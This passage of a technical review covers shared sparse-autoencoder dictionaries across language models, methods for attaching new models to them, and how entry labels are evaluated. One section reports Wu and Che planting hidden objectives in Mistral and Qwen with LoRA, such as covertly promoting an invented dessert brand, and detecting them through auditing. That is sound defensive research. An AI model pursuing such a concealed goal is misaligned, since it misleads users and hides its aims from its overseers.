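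Rebuilding one model's state from another's code works well. The FVE for Qwen3's state is 0.746 with Llama's code and 0.798 with its own. Part of this success comes from the target model, which helps choose the entries and supplies the length for the rescaling. In a stricter test, the source model chose the entries alone and a fixed number replaced the rescaling. The rebuilt states recovered 0.92 to 0.96 of the target's predictive performance, compared with 0.95 to 0.97 from its own code. The codes carry much of the same information, although the shift in the next-token probabilities roughly doubled.

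### Agreement between the models

Good reconstruction from a shared list doesn't guarantee that the models use the list in the same way. Ognev and colleagues selected 128 entries for the same token from each of four models separately and counted the entries selected for all four. For each entry, they also found the 50 text positions where it fired most strongly in each model and counted how many of these two models shared. They then calculated the correlation between the entry's strengths in two models. Tokens where only one of the two used the entry counted as disagreements. The first column of the table is an average over tokens, and the other two are medians over entries.

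| Method | Entries chosen by all four, of 128 | Top positions in common, of 50 | Correlation of strengths |
|---|---|---|---|
| SharedSAE | 58.9 | 31.5 | 0.785 |
| Universal SAE | 49.5 | 28 | 0.000 |
| SPARC | 49.2 | 0 | 0.000 |
| Dedicated SAEs, matched afterwards | – | 13.5 | 0.428 |

SharedSAE's lead in the first column is fairly modest. By chance, the models would have about three entries in common, and they have far more than that under every shared method. The 59 entries that SharedSAE's models have in common also hold most of the information. Using only these entries gives an average FVE of 0.725, compared with 0.746 for the same number of each model's own strongest entries and 0.803 for all 128.

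The zeros for SPARC are a little misleading. When entries are selected using Gemma alone, only 7,719 are used, compared with 31,097 for OLMo. Comparisons that include Gemma therefore cover only a core of frequently used entries, where the correlations are between 0.74 and 0.77. Comparisons among the other three models also cover thousands of entries that rarely fire, and their median correlation is zero. In SharedSAE, each model uses between 24,000 and 25,000 entries, so the agreement covers a much larger part of the dictionary. The baselines also had less training here than in the reconstruction test (8 passes for SPARC and 32 for the Universal SAE, instead of 64), which may have lowered their scores.

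SharedSAE's correlation of 0.785 is about 1.8 times that of the matched dedicated SAEs. To test how well matching works within a single model, the researchers trained two dedicated SAEs on Qwen3 from different random starting points. The best matches had a median correlation of 0.770. Joint training thus produces about as much agreement between different models as matching does between two dictionaries for the same model.

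Another of their measures is how evenly the four models use an entry, from 1 if only one model uses it to 4 if all use it equally often. SharedSAE's entries score 3.88, only slightly above the 3.65 for shuffled entries of similar frequency.

### What each component contributes

The researchers removed or changed one component at a time in a smaller version with 800,000 positions and 256 active entries. Without the normalised vote, Gemma supplied 93% of the total vote, Qwen3 7% and the other two almost nothing. Reconstruction fell only slightly, from 93.0% to 91.9% of the dedicated SAEs' score, so reconstruction error alone would not have revealed that Gemma dominated the vote.

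When the models always selected dictionary entries jointly during training, Gemma could barely select them on its own afterward. Its reconstruction score when selecting alone was 0.155, compared with 0.727 when one randomly chosen model selected the entries half of the time during training. Training failed completely without rescaling between the models.

Each model's own states were reconstructed about equally well with and without the cross-reconstruction loss, but removing it reduced the FVE for reconstructing another model's state from 0.602 to 0.042. Using the same dictionary entries is evidently not enough to make codes interchangeable. The correlation of strengths also fell, from 0.874 to 0.698, and the number of top positions that coincided in all four models fell from 20 of 50 to 10.

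### Does the training itself produce the agreement?

SharedSAE uses three kinds of agreement between models as evidence of a shared space, but its training rewards two of them. The common selection rewards models for using the same entries, and the cross-reconstruction loss rewards them for giving those entries similar strengths. High scores on these two measures could therefore be a result of the training rather than evidence that the models had similar concepts beforehand. The training objective does not include the third kind, agreement in meaning.

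Ognev and colleagues acknowledge this and offer several replies. One is that they measured agreement while each model selected its entries separately, so a joint vote could not have forced the models to agree. This fairly answers part of the objection. However, half of the training steps made all the models use one model's selection, which probably also encouraged their separate selections to agree.

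Shuffling the entries 100 times within groups of similar frequency brought the correlation to about zero, which rules out chance but not an effect of training. On Wikipedia articles, which were not in the dictionary's training data, the median correlation was 0.72, so the agreement isn't limited to the training corpus. This test doesn't rule out an effect of training either, because it used the same encoders that training had aligned.

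Comparing decoder directions depends less on how the models select entries. The researchers used SVCCA, which Lan and colleagues applied to separately trained SAEs, to check whether entries are arranged similarly in each model's space. The score was 0.34, compared with 0.17 for shuffled pairings. The researchers describe this as weaker evidence than the agreement in selection. Together, the two results suggest that the models use the common entries in similar situations but don't arrange the corresponding directions very similarly.

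An experiment on artificial data used three models built around 512 known concepts. The shared dictionary recovered these concepts as well as separate SAEs with free matching did, so forcing models to share entries seems harmless when they have the same concepts. Models with different concepts are a harder case, because a shared dictionary might assign two different concepts to the same entry.

Their strongest reply may be that new models can join the dictionary after its entries are fixed, when the original models can no longer adjust to them. But a new model's encoder and decoder still learn to fit the existing entries. The paper doesn't include a control with randomly initialised models, like the one Lan and colleagues used. Such a control would show how much agreement joint training can produce from the text alone.

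### Rare entries and untested settings

More than half of the dictionary is hard to assess because the models seldom use it. In a sample of 100,000 tokens, entries were selected separately for each model, and the researchers counted an entry as in use in a model if it was selected for at least 0.1% of tokens. By this standard, 10,776 entries were in use in all four models, 1,650 in two or three, and 1,144 in only one. The other 19,190 entries, or 59%, fell below the threshold in every model.

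Small samples also make entries look more specific to one model than they are. Of the 1,397 entries that seemed specific in a sample of 20,000 tokens, only 305 still did in the larger sample. The researchers then took 66 of the remaining candidates whose strengths showed little or no correlation with those in other models and looked at the encoders' scores before TopK. Only 24 responded in a single model, and 21 of those responded only in Gemma.

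These models may have more features of their own than the dictionary shows. The training objective favours entries that are useful for several models, so an entry useful for only one is less likely to be included. Features specific to one model could be part of the roughly 20% of variation that the dictionary leaves unexplained.

SharedSAE's main results come from English text and hidden states about 85% of the way through base models of 1 to 2 billion parameters. A smaller experiment at half depth gave similar reconstruction and somewhat better cross-reconstruction (0.652 instead of 0.602), so the best layer for sharing is still unknown. Nobody has yet shown that the method works on models of the size people commonly use.

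Three dictionaries trained from different starting points reconstructed the states almost equally well, with FVEs within 0.003 of each other, but the researchers also don't report whether the dictionaries contained the same entries. Since Paulo and Belrose found that retrained SAEs often contain different entries, a shared dictionary could be only one of many ways to divide up what the four models have in common.

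### Shared numbers but separate directions

In *Learning a Unified Cross-Model Semantic Dictionary via Gated Bottleneck Sparse Autoencoders*, Zhu and Luo (2026) argue that the Universal SAE and SPARC share only entry indices across models. Each model still has its own decoder, so an entry has a different direction in every model and no single vector represents the concept. The same is true of SharedSAE, where each entry has four decoder columns.

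They propose one shared dictionary for what the models have in common and a private dictionary for each model. Their method first maps every model's states to a common length of 768 numbers with a fixed random matrix. A single encoder then turns the mapped state *a′* of any model into a code *z* with 32 active entries out of 6,144. For each entry, a learned gate *g* between 0 and 1 splits its strength between the shared dictionary *D*<sup>sh</sup> and the model's private one *D*<sup>pr</sup>:

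$$a'_i\approx (z_i\odot g)\,D^{\text{sh}}+\big(z_i\odot(1-g)\big)\,D^{\text{pr}}_i.$$

An entry with a gate *g* of 0.9 sends 90% of its strength to the shared dictionary. Training penalizes the average of *g*(1 − *g*), which is largest at *g* = 0.5 and zero at 0 and 1, so it pushes each entry to become either shared or private. Training also rewards good reconstruction, both from the shared and private parts together and from the shared part alone. Without the reward for the shared part alone, the private dictionaries could end up doing all the reconstruction. Another term rewards similar shared codes for the same image in different models.

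Zhu and Luo tested the method on three vision models. The full reconstruction reached an average FVE of 0.60 and the shared dictionary alone reached 0.54, compared with 0.71 for an SAE trained on one model. They compare the 0.54 with cross-reconstruction scores of 0.41 for SPARC and 0.20 for the Universal SAE. The comparison is unfair because their shared dictionary rebuilds a model's state from that model's own code, while cross-reconstruction uses another model's code. In self-reconstruction, the Universal SAE scored 0.61 and SPARC 0.55, so the new method has no clear advantage there.

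A retrieval test gives a better idea of whether the shared vectors mean the same thing in different models. The researchers took the shared part of one model's state for an image and searched for the closest vector from another model. With four models and about 5,000 images, the correct image came first 3% of the time, compared with 0.02% for random guessing. The vectors do align across models, but far too weakly to be treated as interchangeable.

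How much the objection matters depends on what the dictionary is for. One label for an entry can serve several models if the entry responds to the same concept in each, even if its direction differs between them. Steering a model with an entry from the new method would still require mapping the shared vector back into that model's own space, which again gives each model a different direction. The private dictionaries are a more practical advantage because they can represent features specific to one model. But the balance between shared and private entries depends on a weight that the researchers had to tune by hand, and they have not tested the method on language models.

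## Can a new model be read through an existing dictionary?

The SharedSAE dictionary fits four models because Ognev and colleagues trained it on all four. When a new model comes out, researchers would like to keep the existing entries and labels and learn only a connection between the model and the dictionary. Since 2025, research groups have tried at least four kinds of connection, ranging from a single rotation to a new encoder and decoder. In each case, they run the new model and at least one older model on the same text, and they don't have to relabel the dictionary.

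### Translating a concept with a rotation

The rotation comes from Atlas-Alignment, in which Puri and colleagues started from a labelled dictionary called a concept atlas. Their atlases were published SAEs for layer 20 of Gemma 2 2B, with about 16,000 or 65,000 entries. They ran 500,000 sentences through Gemma and the new model. Because the two models split sentences into different tokens, the researchers kept only the highest value each entry or coordinate reached in a sentence. This gave one row of numbers per sentence for the atlas (*A*<sub>c</sub>) and one for the new model (*A*<sub>s</sub>).

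They then looked for the matrix *T* that best turns the atlas rows into the new model's rows. Mathematicians call this the orthogonal Procrustes problem:

$$\min_T\ \lVert A_s-A_cT^{\top}\rVert_F^2\quad\text{subject to}\quad TT^{\top}=I.$$

The norm adds up the squared differences over all sentences and coordinates, after each row is scaled to length 1. If both spaces have the same number of dimensions, the condition lets *T* rotate or reflect the space but not stretch it. In practice the atlas has more dimensions than the new model's space, so *T* also drops some of the atlas's dimensions.

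Suppose the atlas has only two entries, chess and dreams, and the new model has two coordinates. A sentence about chess gives (1, 0) in the atlas and (0.6, 0.8) in the new model. A sentence about dreams gives (0, 1) and (−0.8, 0.6). A rotation by 53 degrees fits both exactly:

$$T=\begin{pmatrix}0.6&-0.8\\0.8&0.6\end{pmatrix}.$$

Suppose the dreams sentence gives (0, 1) in the new model instead. The two sentences are 37 degrees apart in the new model but 90 degrees apart in the atlas. The best rotation, about 27 degrees, still leaves each sentence about 27 degrees from its direction in the atlas. The method therefore depends on the weak version of universality, that models arrange concepts in similar ways.

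To look for a concept, a researcher writes a query *q* that has a 1 for each relevant atlas entry and a 0 for all the others, and translates it:

$$s=T\,\frac{q}{\lVert q\rVert}.$$

In the first example, the query for chess, (1, 0), becomes (0.6, 0.8). The vector *s* has one number for each coordinate of the new model, and a large number means that the coordinate, which may be a single neuron, is associated with the concept. The whole vector can also be used for steering.

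Puri and colleagues tested the translation on 100 randomly chosen atlas entries. For each entry, they ranked new sentences by how closely each matched the translated entry, then checked whether the sentences that activate the original entry ranked highest. Average precision, which is 1 for a perfect ranking, was between 0.36 and 0.49 depending on the model and layer, compared with 0.046 for a random ranking. The translation clearly preserves some meaning, but the rankings are far from perfect.

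Another test was much more successful. It used 454 neurons in one layer of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct that already had reliable descriptions. A language model wrote 20 sentences for each description, and the sentences' average activations in the atlas became a query, which was translated and used to search for the matching neuron. The mean reciprocal rank, which is 1 if the right neuron always comes first and 0.5 if it always comes second, was 0.97. The reported chance level of 0.015 matches random ranking of 454 candidates. This suggests that the search covered only the well-described neurons, which is easier than searching all the neurons in the layer.

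Limiting *T* to rotations seems to help. Ordinary linear regression, which can stretch the space, scored 0.85 in the retrieval test when fitted on 10,000 sentences but 0.03 when fitted on all 500,000.

To test steering, the researchers wrote queries for ten concepts, such as gardening and video games. Each query combined four to 34 atlas entries. They measured how much steering raised the share of texts about the concept, as a percentage of the gap between the usual share and 100%. Steering one layer of Llama closed 27% to 55% of the gap, compared with 2% to 7% for random directions. Steering five layers at once closed 85%. In GPT-2 and Qwen2.5 3B, steering closed about 24%. The researchers also compared steering vectors computed directly in Llama from example texts with vectors computed from the same texts in the atlas and then translated. The direct vectors closed 38% of the gap on average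 and the translated ones 32%, so translation lost fairly little. These scores use the best steering strength for each concept and don't measure whether the text still reads well.

### Letting older models choose the entries

Atlas-Alignment finds a direction for each labelled concept, but it doesn't describe a hidden state by a short list of active entries. Wu and Che (2026), in *Reference Feature Atlases for Mechanistic Auditing of Language Models*, get such a list from a panel of four older models. They trained a dictionary of 65,536 entries with a single encoder *E* that reads the hidden states of all four models for the same text. To attach a new model, they fit only a linear decoder *D*<sub>★</sub>, which rebuilds the new model's state from the panel's code:

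$$z=E(h_1,\dots,h_4),\qquad \hat h_\star=D_\star z.$$

If the panel activates an entry for phishing, the decoder's column for that entry shows how the new model's state typically changes on such text. A long column suggests that the new model represents the concept strongly. However, only the older models in the panel determine which entries are active, so the code reflects their representations, not the new model's. A model that didn't represent phishing at all would get the same code for a phishing email, but its decoder column for phishing would be very short.

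Wu and Che built two dictionaries from a set of five chat models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, leaving Mistral 7B out of one and Qwen2.5 7B out of the other. They then attached each omitted model to the dictionary built without it. The fraction of variance explained (FVE) was 0.41 for Mistral and 0.27 for Qwen, compared with 0.47 to 0.69 for models included when a dictionary was built. Qwen's FVE was 0.47 when it was included.

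The researchers interpret Qwen's drop from 0.47 to 0.27 as a measure of how much of the model the panel doesn't cover. This is only partly convincing, because the score would probably fall even if all the models had the same concepts. When Qwen is in the panel, the encoder receives Qwen's own hidden state, so its code contains information that isn't available when Qwen is left out. Qwen also has a few coordinates with extreme values, which are hard to reconstruct for reasons that may have little to do with concepts.

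Even so, the entries can change an attached model's behavior. Wu and Che found up to ten entries that distinguish refusing a harmful request from complying with it. Adding these entries' decoder directions raised the share of harmful requests refused from 28% to 58% for Mistral and from 74% to 98% for Qwen. Neither model refused any of 100 harmless requests.

### Looking at what is left over

The part of a state that the decoder can't rebuild may contain concepts that the panel lacks. Wu and Che therefore trained a second, smaller SAE on this remainder, *h*<sub>★</sub> − *D*<sub>★</sub>*z*. To test this, they planted hidden objectives in Mistral and Qwen using LoRA, a method that changes a model's behaviour with a small set of added weights. The three objectives were to promote Lunaria Mousse, an invented dessert brand; to defend Ptolemy's theory of epicycles; and to advocate the Flying Spaghetti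 Monster, a parody deity.

They trained the second SAE on the remainders from answers that showed the objective and from ordinary answers. They then ranked its entries by how much more strongly each fired when the objective was present. An entry for the planted objective came first in all six runs. The best matching entry ranked 12th on average in an ordinary SAE trained on Mistral alone, and 9th in a crosscoder trained on Mistral and Llama.

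The comparison doesn't show that subtracting the panel's reconstruction made the difference. For the dessert brand, the second SAE trained on about 17,000 token positions, all from the answers under study, while the other two methods trained on 400 million tokens of presumably mostly unrelated text. An SAE trained on little besides dessert advertising and matching ordinary answers may well learn a dessert entry without any subtraction. Testing an ordinary SAE trained on the same answers would settle the matter, but Wu and Che don't report one. The second SAE's top entries also separated the two kinds of answers no more sharply than those of the other methods. They fired 8.5 times as strongly on answers with the objective as on those without it, compared with 9.7 times for the ordinary SAE and 10.7 for the crosscoder.

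Suppressing the top six entries while the model wrote its answer removed the planted objective from every answer at a strength of 16. The effect was abrupt, as the objective was still present in 59% of answers at 14 and 5% at 15. The researchers warn that such suppression can make answers generic. They also report that ordinary answers still showed no trace of the objective, but this is a weak check because those answers never contained it.

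The researchers found something less artificial in Qwen's remainder, a group of entries about emergency powers, media suspensions and law-and-order arguments. Suppressing these entries reduced refusals on politically sensitive prompts from 100% to 64%, and the share of answers on social issues that argued from law and order from 100% to 42%. Answers to 100 unrelated prompts, on subjects such as cooking and mathematics, hardly changed. The refusal and law-and-order figures each come from only 20 unpublished prompts. The researchers stress that the finding depends on the panel, because models trained more like Qwen might have covered the same content.

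### Connecting models to a common space

Wu and Che's method requires running the whole panel on every text one wants to study. Kim, Mun and Han (2026), in *One Adapter Pair per Model*, avoid this with a common space that they call the Universal Activation Bus. It has 3,072 dimensions and is dense, so its coordinates have no labels of their own. Each model *m* gets one linear map into the space and one out of it:

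$$z=\Phi_{\text{in}}\big(A^{\text{in}}_mN_m(h)\big),\qquad \hat h=N_m^{-1}\big(A^{\text{out}}_m\Phi_{\text{out}}(z)\big).$$

Here *N* brings a model's coordinates to similar scales and reduces the correlations between them. Each model has its own two matrices *A*, and all models share the two small networks *Φ*. The researchers trained these parts on Llama 3.2 3B, Qwen3 4B, SmolLM2 1.7B and Falcon3 3B. As in SharedSAE, the training objective covers self-reconstruction and cross-reconstruction. It also rewards placing the four models' vectors *z* for the same text closer to each other than to the vectors for other texts.

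To attach a new model, Kim and colleagues freeze all of this and train only the new model's two matrices. They train these matrices to recover the model's own states and to keep its vectors close to the average of the four original models' vectors for the same text.

The results below apply only to models that passed a screening test. For each candidate, the researchers fitted a linear map between its hidden states and those of Llama 3.2 3B, then counted how often the map picked out the matching state from 4,096 held-out ones. Every candidate scored either at least 90% or at most 5%, and the researchers kept only the high scorers. Qwen3 4B, SmolLM2, Falcon3 and OLMo 2 7B scored about 99%. Phi-3.5-mini, Gemma 3 4B, Mistral 7B, Yi 1.5 6B and Apertus 8B scored between 0.1% and 4.7%. Five of these nine candidates failed, so the good results below are weak evidence of how an arbitrary new model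 would perform.

The test is useful in practice because it takes little compute and needs no labels, so one can run it before trying to attach a model. Failing it doesn't prove that a model has different concepts. Wu and Che attached a Mistral 7B model with some success, and Ognev and colleagues built a dictionary that works well for a smaller Gemma 3 model. The failures may have more to do with how the numbers are distributed in these models, or with the limits of this particular linear map.

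### How well the attached model works

OLMo is the main test of the common space because Kim and colleagues left it out of the original training. In more than 99% of cases, OLMo's vector for an ordinary text was closest to another model's vector for the same text. On a harder set of 3,600 texts about nine topics, many of them similar to one another, the share fell to between 61% and 69%.

OLMo's states lose more in passing through the common space than those of the four original models, with an FVE of 0.734 compared with 0.982 to 0.989. This is probably because OLMo's states have 4,096 numbers and the common space has only 3,072, or 75% as many. Since *N* gives most directions a similar weight, a space of that size can't keep much more than 75% of the variation. The loss does little harm to OLMo's predictions, as replacing its state with the rebuilt one raised the cross-entropy, the usual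 measure of error in predicting the next token, by 0.043.

Attaching worked for ten more models with 1 to 15 billion parameters, but they all come from the Llama, Qwen, SmolLM and Falcon families used to build the space. The evidence for attaching a model from a new family therefore comes mostly from OLMo.

Once a model is attached, tools already trained in the common space can be applied to it. Kim and colleagues trained a classifier, or probe, for each of nine topics on the four original models and applied it unchanged to OLMo. The average AUROC, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect separation, was 0.959 for OLMo and 0.966 for the original models. OLMo's score was noticeably lower only on bias, at 0.853 compared with at least 0.956 for the original models. Some of these tests are rather easy, though. For example, the toxicity probe has to distinguish toxic online comments from news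 articles, which it could do by their style.

The researchers also trained a single SAE with 32,768 entries on vectors from the four original models. It activates 32 entries for each text. When two models' vectors for the same text are encoded, about 24 of the 32 active entries are the same. The overlap is just as high for pairs that include OLMo. As with SharedSAE, the training probably encourages this overlap, here by placing the models' vectors for a text close together.

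The shared SAE is less accurate than dedicated ones. Replacing OLMo's state with the shared SAE's reconstruction raised the cross-entropy by 0.398, compared with 0.128 for an SAE trained on OLMo alone. For the original models, the increase was two to six times as large as with a dedicated SAE. Kim and colleagues calculate that the shared SAE retains 94% to 99% of the dedicated SAEs' usefulness, but on their scale 100% is the dedicated SAE's performance and 0% is the performance with the whole state set to zero. Zeroing the state damages the model's predictions so badly that almost any reasonable reconstruction would score well.

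They also tested whether one model can continue from another's state. They took model A's state for the last token of a text, halfway through the model, translated it and replaced model B's own state with it. B's upper layers then predicted the next token. In 72% to 88% of cases, depending on the pair, the prediction was the same as B would normally make, although A and B normally agree only 59% to 67% of the time. B can evidently use the translated state. But its upper layers could also use B's own states for all the earlier tokens, so the test doesn't show that A's lower half and B's upper half would work together as a complete model.

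### Training the new model to use the old entries

Ognev and colleagues give the new model its own SAE encoder and decoder, as SharedSAE does for its original models. They train only this new pair and keep the original encoders and decoders frozen. In half of the training steps, the original encoders jointly determine which dictionary entries are active, and in the other half the new encoder alone does. The new encoder thus learns to activate the entries that the original encoders activate for the same text.

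To test this, they trained four dictionaries on three models each, then attached the left-out model to each dictionary. Using its own selection of entries, the attached model reached an FVE between 0.769 and 0.812, which is 97% to 98% of the FVE of a dedicated SAE. Both the attached models and these dedicated SAEs were trained for only eight passes through the data. The attached models reached about 94% to 96% of the FVE of the paper's fully trained dedicated SAEs.

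The method also worked for models that differ more from the original four. Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a chat version of one of the originals, reached 100.6% of its dedicated SAE's score, and Hunyuan-1.8B, from a different company, reached 101%. Scores above 100% probably mean that the dedicated SAEs still had room to improve. Qwen3.5-2B was a harder test because three quarters of its blocks use linear attention, which takes less compute than standard attention and which none of the original models has. It reached an FVE of 0.779, or 97% of its dedicated SAE's score. When training left out the steps in which the model chose dictionary entries by itself, its FVE was only 0.349 when it later had to choose them by itself.

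Ognev and colleagues also compared their method with a linear alignment similar to Atlas-Alignment and with a decoder fitted using Wu and Che's method. The table also gives the correlation of strengths with the original models, except for the decoder-only method, in which the new model has no strengths of its own.

| Attached model | Method | FVE as share of dedicated SAE's | Correlation of strengths |
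|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-1B | New encoder and decoder | 98.4% | 0.785 |
| Gemma-3-1B | Linear alignment | 69.2% | 0.722 |
| Gemma-3-1B | Decoder only | 79.5% | – |
| Qwen3.5-2B | New encoder and decoder | 97.2% | 0.784 |
| Qwen3.5-2B | Linear alignment | 67.0% | 0.757 |
| Qwen3.5-2B | Decoder only | 88.1% | – |

They implemented both competing methods themselves and applied them to their own dictionary, so the figures aren't a direct test of the published systems. Puri and colleagues designed their alignment for finding and steering concepts and never claimed that it rebuilds individual hidden states. The comparison also leaves out the second SAE that Wu and Che use for the remainder. Still, it is the only comparison that applies these methods to the same dictionary and models.

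The large gap in reconstruction is expected, because a new encoder and decoder have far more trainable parameters, about 67 million each for a model with hidden states of length 2,048. The gap in correlation is much smaller, so a researcher who only wants to know roughly which entries a new model activates could get most of that information from a linear map.

### What each method requires

All four methods need access to the new model's hidden states, so they don't work on a model available only through a chat window. Each connection covers just one layer. The resource figures below are for one connection and exclude building and labelling the original dictionary.

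| Method | Fitted for the new model | Text used | Models needed to read a new text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atlas-Alignment | One rotation | 500,000 sentences | New model |
| Reference feature atlas | One linear decoder | 52,622 token positions for Mistral with a planted objective | New model and the whole panel |
| Universal Activation Bus | Two linear maps | 100,000 token positions | New model |
| SharedSAE | SAE encoder and decoder | 3.9 million token positions | New model |

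Two of the methods would work with much less text. With 50,000 sentences, Atlas-Alignment's retrieval score fell only from 0.97 to 0.94. With 10,000 positions, OLMo's vectors matched those of the other models on ordinary text about as often as with 100,000, although its FVE fell from 0.734 to 0.696. SharedSAE needs the most text, but attaching one of its original models took less than 50 minutes on a single GPU. For most users, the choice of method will probably depend more on what they want to do than on the difference in compute. Atlas-Alignment is enough to search for a known concept or steer towards it, but describing the state token by token and rebuilding it requires a trained encoder and decoder.

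### How to notice a missing concept

None of these connections adds an entry to the old dictionary. If the new model has learned a concept that the older models lack, Atlas-Alignment still returns a direction for every query, and SharedSAE still returns 128 entries for every token. The output looks complete even if the most important concept in a text is missing.

The overall FVE is unlikely to reveal the problem. Suppose the missing concept occurs in one token out of a thousand, and the dictionary explains 50 percentage points less of the variation in those tokens. If all tokens vary by similar amounts, the overall FVE falls by only 0.0005. A more informative test compares the dictionary's FVE on texts about the suspected concept with that of a dedicated SAE on the same texts.

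A check that takes less work is to train one classifier for the concept on the model's original hidden states and another on the states rebuilt from the dictionary. If only the first works, the dictionary has lost the concept. If both work but no single entry responds to the concept, the dictionary may be spreading it over several entries. Kim and colleagues' probes are a check of this kind for their common space. For the four original models, probes in the common space did as well as probes trained on each model's own states, so the space seems to preserve those nine topics.

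Such checks work only for concepts that somebody already suspects. For unexpected ones, the best available tool is probably an SAE trained on the remainder, as Wu and Che propose, but its entries need careful checking. On ordinary text, their SAEs used 6,723 entries for Qwen's remainder and 2,939 for Mistral's. Many of these may describe reconstruction errors or finer versions of existing concepts. Training the same kind of SAE on the remainder of a model that the dictionary was built for would help, because an entry that also appears there is unlikely to be specific to the new model.

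A trained encoder could also map a concept specific to the new model onto an existing entry, making the entry's label wrong for that model even though the reconstruction is good. This could happen most easily with entries that the original models hardly ever use, which make up more than half of SharedSAE's dictionary. To detect this, one can run an original model on the texts that activate the entry most strongly in the new model. If the entry doesn't activate in the original model, its label is unreliable for the new one.

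## How are entries named, and do the names hold in other models?

Attaching a new model to an old dictionary saves work only if the old labels are accurate for both the original models and the new one. Dictionaries have too many entries for people to label by hand, so researchers have a language model write the labels and usually use one to grade them too.

### Writing a label

A language model names an entry by reading the passages on which the entry fires most strongly, with the active tokens marked, and proposing a short description of what the passages have in common. Bills and colleagues at OpenAI introduced this procedure for single neurons in *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (2023).

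They also introduced a test in which a language model is given only the label and some new passages, and predicts how strongly the neuron will fire on each token. The score is the correlation between the predicted and real values. This test takes a lot of compute, so *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (Paulo, Mallen and colleagues, 2024) proposed two tests that only require simple judgements. In detection, the language model picks out the passages in which the entry fires. In fuzzing, it judges whether the entry fires on a passage's highlighted tokens.

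The choice of passages affects the label. *FADE* (Puri, Jain and colleagues, 2025) reports that Bills and colleagues used the five passages that activate the entry most strongly. Paulo and colleagues used 40, and found that labels cover more of an entry's activity when the passages are drawn at random from all those that activate it. Using only the strongest passages tends to produce concise labels that miss part of that activity.

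Many researchers still name entries using only the texts that activate them most strongly. In *Aligning Sentence Embeddings to Human Concepts via Sparse Autoencoders*, Shin and Kim (2026) labelled entries from an SAE applied to E5, a sentence-embedding model. They gave GPT-4o-mini about ten sentences for each entry, and it marked the entry as unlabelable if the sentences had nothing clear in common. This check is useful, but it uses the same sentences as the label, so it cannot show whether the label predicts anything about other texts.

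The common thread among the texts that activate an entry may also be superficial. One of Shin and Kim's entries, "Ajax", fires on sentences about a football club, a warship and a hero of the Trojan War. Another, labelled "Rosetta & Rose Entities", fires on a translation program called Rosetta and a school called Rosemont Elementary, so it probably responds to spelling. Some researchers label only the entries they need. In *Beyond the Black Box*, Tatsat and Shater (2026) trained classifiers on SAE entries to predict when an AI agent needs a tool, and had a language model describe a few selected entries.

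### A label that fits only the strongest texts

To see how a label can look better than it is, consider an invented entry and a sample of 100,000 texts. The ten strongest texts are all about chess, so the language model proposes "chess". The whole sample looks like this:

| Texts | Entry fires strongly | Entry fires weakly | Entry doesn't fire | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| About chess | 90 | 210 | 100 | 400 |
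| About something else | 10 | 690 | 98,900 | 99,600 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 99,000 | 100,000 |

The label fits 90 of the 100 texts on which the entry fires most strongly, but it is much worse at predicting whether the entry fires at all. The entry fires on 300 of the 400 texts that match the label, a precision of 0.75. The label matches 300 of the 1,000 texts on which the entry fires, a recall of 0.30. The other 700 texts might be about card games, sports tournaments or military strategy.

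A broader label, such as "games and contests", could do better. If it matches 1,200 texts and the entry fires on 850 of them, precision is 0.71 and recall is 0.85. But a language model that sees only the ten strongest texts has no evidence that the label should be broader. A test that compares only the strongest texts with random ones would also miss the problem, because "chess" separates these two groups very well.

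### The four FADE measures

Puri and colleagues' framework, short for Feature Alignment to Description Evaluation, scores a label in four ways. For clarity, a language model writes new texts that match the label. If *p* is the share of pairs in which one of these texts activates the entry more strongly than a random natural text does, the score is

$$\mathrm{clarity}=|2p-1|.$$

A label that makes no difference has *p* = 0.5 and scores 0. A score of 0.9 means that the written text either wins or loses in 95% of pairs, because the formula ignores the sign. Low clarity means the label is wrong or not specific enough to write from. In one of the researchers' examples, an entry labeled "belt" activates on the expression "under someone's belt", and texts about trouser belts don't activate it.

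Responsiveness applies the same formula to natural texts only. A language model rates each text 0, 1 or 2 for how clearly it expresses the concept, and the researchers drop the 1s. In the chess example, a chess text activates the entry more strongly than a non-chess text in about 87% of pairs, counting ties as half, so the score is about 0.74. If the score is low, texts about the concept don't activate the entry much more than other texts. The label may be wrong, or so broad that most texts matching it don't activate the entry.

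Purity measures how exclusively the entry fires on the concept. It treats the entry as a detector, so precision is now the share of the texts on which the entry fires that match the label. The score is the average precision over all thresholds *j* for how strongly the entry must fire:

$$\mathrm{purity}=\sum_j (r_j-r_{j-1})\,p_j,$$

where *p* is the precision and *r* the recall at each threshold. Counting only strong activity, the chess entry has a precision of 90/100 = 0.90 and a recall of 90/400 = 0.225. Counting all activity, its precision is 0.30 and its recall 0.75. The purity is therefore about 0.225 × 0.90 + 0.525 × 0.30 = 0.36, and the 100 chess texts on which the entry doesn't fire add almost nothing. Puri and colleagues pick texts by activation level instead of using a whole corpus, so their figures would differ. Low purity can mean that the entry responds to several unrelated things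 or that the label describes only part of one broad thing. The score can't distinguish between the two.

Faithfulness is about the entry's effect. The researchers multiply its strength by various factors while the model continues random texts, and a language model counts how many continuations express the concept. If *R*<sub>0</sub> is the share with the entry set to zero and *R*<sub>max</sub> the highest share at any factor,

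$$\mathrm{faithfulness}=\frac{\max(R_{\max}-R_0,\,0)}{1-R_0}.$$

A rise from 2% to 30% would score 0.29. Even if the score is low, the label may still describe well when the entry fires, because an entry can detect a concept without making the model write about it. The measure also misses entries that suppress a concept, and it doesn't account for whether the continuations still make sense.

### How good are typical labels?

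Puri and colleagues scored the labels of 1,000 random entries from published SAEs for layer 20 of Gemma 2 2B. They compared labels from Neuronpedia, a public website for browsing SAE entries, with labels they wrote themselves.

| SAE size and labels | Clarity | Responsiveness | Purity | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16,000 entries, Neuronpedia | 0.43 | 0.67 | 0.60 | 0.17 |
| 16,000 entries, new labels | 0.57 | 0.78 | 0.69 | 0.17 |
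| 65,000 entries, Neuronpedia | 0.29 | 0.64 | 0.56 | 0.13 |
| 65,000 entries, new labels | 0.46 | 0.71 | 0.66 | 0.15 |

The new labels do better, but the researchers had used FADE to improve their instructions to the labelling model, which gives the new labels an advantage on these measures. Labels for the larger SAE are worse on every measure. The researchers suspect that its entries stand for finer distinctions, which are harder to put into words.

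Average clarity depended heavily on the labelling model, at 0.39 with Llama 3.2 1B and 0.61 with GPT-4o. Giving the labelling model 50 passages instead of five raised clarity only from 0.56 to 0.60. Describing an entry by the output tokens it promotes raised faithfulness from 0.21 to 0.29 but lowered clarity from 0.57 to 0.38. Evidently, a description can capture what activates an entry well without capturing what the entry does.

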